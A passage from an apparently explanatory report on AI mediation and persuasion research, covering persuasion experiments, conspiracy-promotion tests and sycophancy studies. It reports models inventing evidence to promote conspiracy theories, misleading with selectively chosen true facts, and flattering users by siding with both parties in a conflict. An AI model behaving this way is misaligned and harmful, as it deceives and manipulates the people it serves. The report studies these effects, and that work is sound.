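The earlier check for false agreement is also useful in cases like these. Before signing, Ruth and Daniel could each say separately whether the statement would let a manager discipline somebody for swearing, or for an offensive post on a private account. If their answers differ, they can change the statement or add a sentence saying what they haven't settled. Zaghouani proposes a similar "tension" line for every draft, along with a record of which contributions led to which clauses. To test one of these links, the system would rewrite the statement without the contribution and check whether the clause changed. This scheme is only a proposal so far. Sometimes people may reasonably choose a vague statement and leave the details for later, as long as they know they are doing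 so.

### Drifting towards the model's wording

A related worry is that a group will end up thinking in the model's terms. After two-thirds of the rounds in the 2024 experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The model may have put their views into better words, or they may have adopted its framing of the issue, and we can't tell which from the survey.

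Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found a strong pull of this kind in a simpler task. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions, so the group could settle on common wording. When AI agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. Groups with few agents tended to use words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups of mostly agents used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

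These agents were participants describing shapes, which is very different from mediating an argument about values. But a mediator that drafts every statement has even more control over the wording. The obvious remedy is for it to reuse people's own phrases. When the researchers told the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, the agents' influence on the ideas, relative to their influence on the vocabulary, fell by 43%.

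### Whether people accept a machine in this role

None of this helps if people refuse to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people chosen to represent the German population. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as the work of an AI and the other three as the work of a human.

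Respondents were slightly less willing to join a discussion when an AI rather than a human did the task (by about 0.15 standard deviations), and they expected the discussion to be of slightly lower quality (by about 0.22). They were especially hesitant about AI summarising and organising arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but they rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

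The penalty was small or absent among people who saw AI as beneficial and not very risky. If people who distrust AI stay away, an AI-mediated discussion will overrepresent those who like it, however fairly the system treats participants. The groups in the 2024 experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements and still tended to prefer them to human ones. But those people had already agreed to take part, whereas the German respondents were judging a description. Some sceptics might well change their minds if they took part. German attitudes may also have changed since early 2025.

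In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested, as one compromise, that a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. This would keep a person in charge and might preserve some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but it would save less time. In a small dispute like Ruth and Daniel's, the mediator can ask both of them beforehand whether they are willing to use an AI, and find a human if either says no.

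## How far a model arguing for one side can move people, and by what means

A mediation tool should be neutral on whether Ruth and Daniel's organisation adopts a code. But Ruth could also tell a chatbot to win Daniel over. Several large experiments since 2025 have measured how far such conversations change people's views, and some have also examined why.

As recently as mid-2025, published research suggested that models and humans persuade about equally well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Its search ended that May, so several of the studies tested models as old as GPT-3, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The results also varied far more than chance would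 explain. One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found that a model discussing quiz questions was more persuasive than people who could earn bonuses for persuading, whether it argued for right or wrong answers.

### AI against expert persuaders

The human persuaders in those studies were mostly amateurs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments, first reported in June 2026 and updated that November, cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

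In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, then discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it. They were not told whether their partner was human. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

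| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Recruited through a survey website | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Came through a four-round persuasion contest and competed for cash prizes | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Had competed at world championships, chose and researched their issues, practised for about 1.5 hours, and could win £1,000 bonuses | 4.6 |
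| 43 coached debaters | Also had a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week ahead and competed for cash prizes | 5.9 |

Canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points compared with the control group. The AI moved people nearly twice as much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that skill varied little within each group of humans, and that no individual persuader did better than the AI.

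The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Afterwards they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The fairest comparison is the 6.0-point gap between the uncoached debaters and the AI in their own experiment. Coaching may have gained them a couple of points, but the gaps come from separate experiments and the second had fewer debaters, so some of the improvement could have other causes.

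Telling stories or trying to build rapport instead of citing facts doesn't seem to explain why the humans lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening. These conversations were neither more nor less persuasive than those in which humans led with facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

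### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The more obvious difference is that the AI wrote more, and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore made some AI systems match the debaters' message length and speed. Delaying the messages was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day to bring the overall average to the goal. If the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations, its target for the rest would be 41.

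The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one, which put it level with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal one. Participants rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, each about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much.

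Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI no longer differed clearly. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports an earlier, simpler experiment that fits this pattern, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when discussing lifestyle choices and wrote eight sentences for every two of theirs.

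This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from volume, since it had no advantage over the coached debaters without it. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages together. If the claims do matter, each one might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it, which would be the most worrying explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

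The humans may also have been less persuasive because the chat didn't let them paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner would have a file of prepared answers to paste from.

### A pound for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in earlier research.

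Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Claude did better partly because it persuaded more people to give, but mostly because those who gave donated more.

The sums were small. Claude's 1,528 conversations raised roughly £325 more than the same number of control conversations would have. AppcoUK's own fundraising figures work out to more than £36 per donor, and people may be less willing to give away their own £36 than a pound a researcher has just given them. The canvassers also had to type, whereas they normally talk to people. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations.

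### Model size, training and instructions

A project earlier and larger than these experiments compared AI systems with one another, rather than with people, to see what makes some more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions.

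Larger models were more persuasive. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. But post-training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. The researchers estimated that a model would need about a hundred times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from size alone.

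The researchers also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations made no significant difference. A reward model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, worked better. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the shift in people's views by 2.3 points for open models, but by only 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. It raised the shift produced by a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Somebody without access to a leading company's models could therefore still build a capable persuader.

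Instructions made a similar difference. The researchers tested seven strategies against a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing.

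Here too, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, the slowed AI's drop from 37 claims to 12 in the later experiment should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but the actual reduction was 4.2. The two studies used different models and participants, but we would expect a smaller reduction if each additional claim adds less than the one before.

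### Personal information

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of using personal data to tailor a model's arguments to each individual, a common fear about AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. Some models received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. In other versions, the training or the reward model also used details such as age, gender, ideology and party.

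By contrast, a smaller experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that personal information made GPT-4 a more persuasive debater but didn't help human debaters, according to Reason. Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants for each of the experiment's comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, so the larger study is the better guide to the size of the effect.

Tailoring may still be useful despite these two results, because any chatbot can respond to what a person has just written, even if it has no other information about them. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Part of this is probably because a conversation contains more material, but part may come from answering the person's own objections. If Daniel tells a chatbot that he worries about cynicism, that is more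 useful for persuading him than his age or job title.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The same 2025 study also checked whether the persuasive facts were true. A model with web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

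| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older one | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 percentage points |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 percentage points |
| Newer GPT-4o told to use facts and evidence | more persuasive | 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions |

The conversations expected to be most persuasive, given the combination of model, training, instructions and personal information, moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

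The evidence does not suggest that falsehoods persuade better than facts. For a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were not more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become more persuasive. That test was fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, the false claims appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones.

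People don't seem to penalize falsehoods much either. In the 2026 experiments, participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If a chatbot gives Daniel 37 claims in 14 minutes, he has about 20 seconds to assess each one.

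### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than opinions about a candidate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested persuasion about candidates during real campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the person's views.

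*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that accompanied the study, reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The commentary puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point, though vote choice is a different measure from a rating of support. The chatbot was more persuasive with people who opposed its candidate than with those who already leaned that way, and when it discussed policies rather than personality.

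The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects on opposition voters were larger. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes shifts of 10 points or more in many cases. About one in ten participants there reported a change in how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The researchers also found a double-digit shift when they tested a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. A plausible reason this shift was larger than in the US presidential experiment is that most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024 and much less about psychedelics, so a chatbot had more to tell them.

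In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, though both had the same instructions to be factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may be uneven.

### People argue back less with an AI

Participants in the election study knew that an AI would try to persuade them. This may have made them more guarded, though there is some evidence that people resist a machine less than a person. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought their partner was another participant and others thought it was a chatbot. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the opinion each participant first gave.

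People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They contradicted their partner less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. According to Tomaino, people argue less with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, many described its opinions as fixed or hard-coded. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade, because each rebuttal requires them to think of another reason for what they already believe.

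If this is right, the AI's advantage should shrink when people have a reason to argue with it or can't argue with anyone. Tomaino reports that the advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer.

Other research complicates this account. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that the psychologists Tormala and Lu found people more open to opposing messages they think an AI wrote, because they consider AI better informed and less biased. Their explanation doesn't depend on people having a chance to argue. In the debunking experiments, conspiracy believers changed their minds even when they thought they were talking to a human. Gadget's *What happens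 when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports a University of Michigan finding that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. People may care less about winning an argument over exercise than one over abortion, so Tomaino's effect could be weaker on the subjects that matter most.

Still, participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the normal version. If they were more likely to think it was a person, they may have argued back more, which could account for some of the 4.2 points it lost, rather than the missing claims. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling everyone what they are talking to and varying only the pace.

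### One paid conversation in text

Nearly all of these results come from adults who had signed up for paid online surveys and talked once with a stranger about a subject the researchers chose. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Few people would spend 14 minutes debating British policy with a chatbot if nobody paid them, so field experiments are needed to find out what happens when people are free to do something else.

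The main outcome in these experiments is a rating people give a minute or two after the conversation ends. In the 2025 *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Most of the change from a single conversation was therefore gone within a year, but the AI's remaining effect makes it unlikely that people had only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear. People who use chatbots every day could hear the same case many times, and these experiments didn't measure whether the effects would then add up.

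The gap might be smaller in speech, because an AI talking aloud couldn't deliver 294 words in under a second. It might be smaller still when the persuader is someone the listener knows. The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they were trying to convince, whereas Daniel has worked with Ruth and knows whether to trust her judgement. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether a chatbot would persuade him more effectively than she would.

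## Whether AI persuasion favours true beliefs

A chatbot that out-argues experts would be less worrying if it were most persuasive when it was right. One argument for expecting this goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. If people respond to good reasons, and a lie is harder to defend than to refute, more persuasion should on balance make beliefs more accurate. AI might strengthen this effect, because the quality of arguments should matter more when anyone can produce them with almost no effort.

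The argument has three premises, which researchers can test separately:

- People can tell good reasons from bad ones, at least on average.
- A false claim is harder to defend than to refute, even for a skilled persuader.
- People hear the case for the truth often enough for its advantage to count.

If people can tell good reasons from bad ones, and arguing for a falsehood leaves a persuader with worse reasons, the same model should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and prompts they tested tended to be the least accurate, which is a bad sign. But those models argued for political positions, few of which are simply true or false, so a proper test needs claims that are clearly true or clearly false.

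### One model on both sides of a conspiracy theory

In 2026 Costello and colleagues ran such a test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rather than one they believed as in the 2024 debunking experiment, so a model could move them in either direction. The model then argued for or against the theory, and was allowed to invent evidence in all but the third experiment. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

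The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. There was no control group, because control conversations in earlier experiments had barely changed belief.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | up 13.6 | down 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | up 11.9 | down 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | up 4.6 | down 11.0 |
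| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 | down 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 | down 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | up 20.9 | down 18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Its standard safeguards made no visible difference, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show, which is that debunking produced more large changes in belief than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon it.

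People's opinions of the model gave them little protection against being misled. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it debunked one. Participants also rated the misleading arguments as stronger and more informative, and found the model less adversarial when it made them. The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in trust was not statistically significant. However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments found slightly better ratings after debunking, so we shouldn't conclude that people prefer a model that misleads them.

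Correction worked well. After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had read the whole conversation, rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the participant had talked to any model. In the fourth, people whose theory had been debunked also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down, so the correction didn't just reverse whatever people had last heard. This is good evidence that lies are easy to refute, but outside an experiment, people misled by a chatbot don't normally get this kind of correction.

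### What a model will agree to argue

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Promotion became much weaker, while debunking worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. People weren't randomly assigned between this experiment and the earlier ones, but the drop in promotion's effect is large.

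GPT-5.2 did something similar without being told to. In the fourth experiment it had the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in 16%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. A company can evidently build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but three of the four companies had not.

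### What people would pass on

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model debunked the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22 points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. There was no clear change for Gemini.

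This difference is large, given that the same conversations moved private belief about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs might spread less from person to person than true ones, even if a chatbot can persuade people of both equally well. However, nobody published these posts. People who privately believe a falsehood may also still vote or make medical decisions based on it.

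### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu and colleagues tested persuasion on questions that many people could already answer, whereas people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory may know little that they could use against a persuader. They recruited 1,242 people and gave 888 of them a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for accuracy, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion.

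Quiz takers earned a bonus that depended on their accuracy. Those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, raising accuracy to 78.0% or lowering it to 62.4%.

When Claude argued for the truth, accuracy rose by 12.2 points, eliminating about 41% of the mistakes people would otherwise have made. When it argued against the truth, accuracy fell by 15.1 points, and people lost about 22% of the answers they would have got right. The drop was larger in points, but people who already get 70% right have much more room to get worse than to get better. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, about 34% of mistakes were eliminated and 23% of correct answers were lost.

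By this measure the truth did have an advantage. This may have come from what people already knew, since some of the questions were very easy. One asked whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and even a very good persuader would struggle to argue for the wrong answer.

### Who can resist a falsehood

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model assigned to argue for one of the answers.

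When a model disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the truth and 71% if it didn't. Nearly all of the truth's advantage came from people who were confident. The researchers estimate that the advantage was about one percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. People who were right were much harder to mislead when they were confident, but people who were wrong were only slightly harder to correct.

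Confidence alone doesn't explain this, because people who were confident but wrong gave way more often. More likely, those who were right had reasons they could set against the model's. Their advantage also disappeared when the adviser stated an answer without discussing it, so people seem to need an argument in which they can find the flaw. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so they could not use their confidence to tell which arguments to resist.

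The experiments also show that some lies are hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the participant has to say when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine, and models told to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one once in 1,467. But GPT-5, which the researchers used in the last experiment, didn't give up in any of its 702 conversations. They had removed the sourdough question by then, which explains part of the difference, but better models may also be better at defending a lie.

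The last experiment provides some further evidence for that suspicion. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The advantage of arguing for the truth was about twice as large for humans (32 percentage points, compared with 15 for GPT-5), although that difference could be due to chance.

A persuasive model that lies might still lose its influence if people learned to ignore it. In the first two experiments, the final discussion covered a question the participant felt unsure about. When participants were told the right answer after each earlier discussion, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Liu and colleagues did find that Claude's success with wrong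 answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. Their quiz takers had money at stake, which may have made them more alert.

Jones and colleagues also note that the true answer in their experiments was nearly always the one the model would have given if asked directly. The advantage may therefore go to whatever answer the model's training favours, which won't be the truth if the training data are wrong or a developer has slanted them.

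### Misleading with true statements

A persuasive chatbot can also choose which true findings to mention. Suppose twelve organisations have tried an unenforced code of conduct, and complaints fell in three, rose in two and stayed the same in seven. One chatbot could mention only the three where complaints fell, and another only the two where they rose, and both would be giving accurate figures.

This is called paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines as presenting literally true statements with the intention to mislead. Selecting which facts to present is only one way to do it. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how models distort facts to serve a goal, cites research showing that the order of arguments and the wording of equivalent facts also affect people's judgements. For example, "complaints halved" sounds more impressive than "complaints fell from four to two".

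A rule that every claim must be accurate would allow both chatbots' answers, even though they lead to opposite conclusions. The rule applies to each statement separately, but the false impression comes from omissions. To catch it, a checker would have to know about all twelve organisations and decide which ones a fair answer needs to mention.

Costello and colleagues found that a model told to be accurate could still increase belief in conspiracy theories. The instruction cut the share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory from 23% to 6%. But when the model did go along with promoting the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. Among the standard version's conversations, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average increase. Most conspiracy theories come with plenty of suggestive facts, such as a missing document or a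 witness who changed their story, and a model can recite these without lying.

The instruction still reduced the overall effect of promotion by more than half, so it is worth using. It probably works best on well-known theories, where the model was trained on the rebuttals and can identify what is true. On a little-studied question like unenforced codes, a model may have no such knowledge to constrain it.

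### How often a model argues for the truth

The overall effect also depends on which side the model takes. If Claude argued for the right answer in a proportion p of quiz questions, accuracy would change by

12.2 × p − 15.1 × (1 − p)

points on average, which is positive only if p is above about 55%. For DeepSeek, the threshold is about 68%. These thresholds would be lower on subjects where people start out knowing less, because they would have fewer right answers to lose.

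An ordinary chatbot probably exceeds them on most factual questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But these chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone. With only a system prompt, Costello and colleagues turned three of the four leading models into effective promoters of falsehoods.

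The hopeful argument therefore holds only under fairly narrow conditions. People can tell good reasons from bad ones when they already know something about the subject. Lies are harder to defend when someone able to refute them takes part, or when the model resists telling them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is usually protected only by the model's honesty, which whoever writes its instructions can often override.

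## Influence that nobody asked for

A model can also change people's beliefs when nobody has told it to persuade anyone. Suppose Daniel leaves a tense meeting about the code of conduct and asks an ordinary chatbot whether Ruth is being unreasonable. The chatbot may well tell him he is right, because it has only his account and its developers trained it partly on what users like to read. If Ruth asks the same chatbot about Daniel that evening, it may tell her that she is right too.

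### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often this happens with 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's readers had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

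The researchers then asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed the person's behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who received endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who received disapproval, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two more experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after endorsement. Whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI made no difference to these judgements.

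The study compared endorsement with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

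That sounds reassuring, but it may have another explanation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. If Daniel describes his quarrel with Ruth and the chatbot lists some considerations, he may conclude that it found nothing wrong with his behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A mediator interviewing Daniel should therefore avoid praising him and also ask him how Ruth would describe the same meeting.

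The worst case for a mediator is a model that agrees with both parties. *When the market asks no price* cites a test called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases. Neither user would notice, because each sees only their own conversation.

### How agreement can push two people apart

Ruth and Daniel could end up disagreeing more even if everything the assistant told them was true. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that unenforced codes work and he thinks there is a 40% chance. There are six studies, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each favourable result is twice as likely if codes work as if they don't, and each unfavourable result is half as likely. Anyone who reads all six should keep their original estimate, because the results cancel out.

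Now suppose a sycophantic assistant shows each of them only the three studies that support their view. Ruth's odds double three times, from 3 to 2 up to 12 to 1, so she becomes 92% confident that codes work. Daniel's odds halve three times, and he drops to 8%. The gap between them has grown from 20 points to more than 80. Their only mistake was to assume that the assistant had chosen the studies without regard to their opinions.

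Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general version of this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If an assistant generates its evidence from what the user already believes, a rational user who takes that evidence at face value grows more confident, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

An experiment with 557 people tested the idea. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" will feel confirmed by 8, 10, 12, whereas 2, 8, 14 would expose the mistake. When the sequences had nothing to do with people's guesses, 29.5% found the rule. With GPT-5.1 behaving as it normally does, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot instructed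 to be agreeable. The puzzle makes it unusually easy to stay wrong, because a sequence that fits a narrower guess can never reveal the broader rule.

The effect on political opinions is smaller. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In that experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

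According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher than in the control group. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Two people on opposite sides who each moved 2.68 points further out would end up about five points further apart.

The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Sycophantic chatbots that supplied facts made attitudes more extreme than disagreeable ones that supplied facts, but without facts there was no difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So a mediator that gave no compliments could still entrench people's views through its selection of evidence. People would be unlikely to notice this, because participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable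 ones highly biased.

### Evidence that ordinary assistants bring people together

The best evidence against this worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes with a chatbot.

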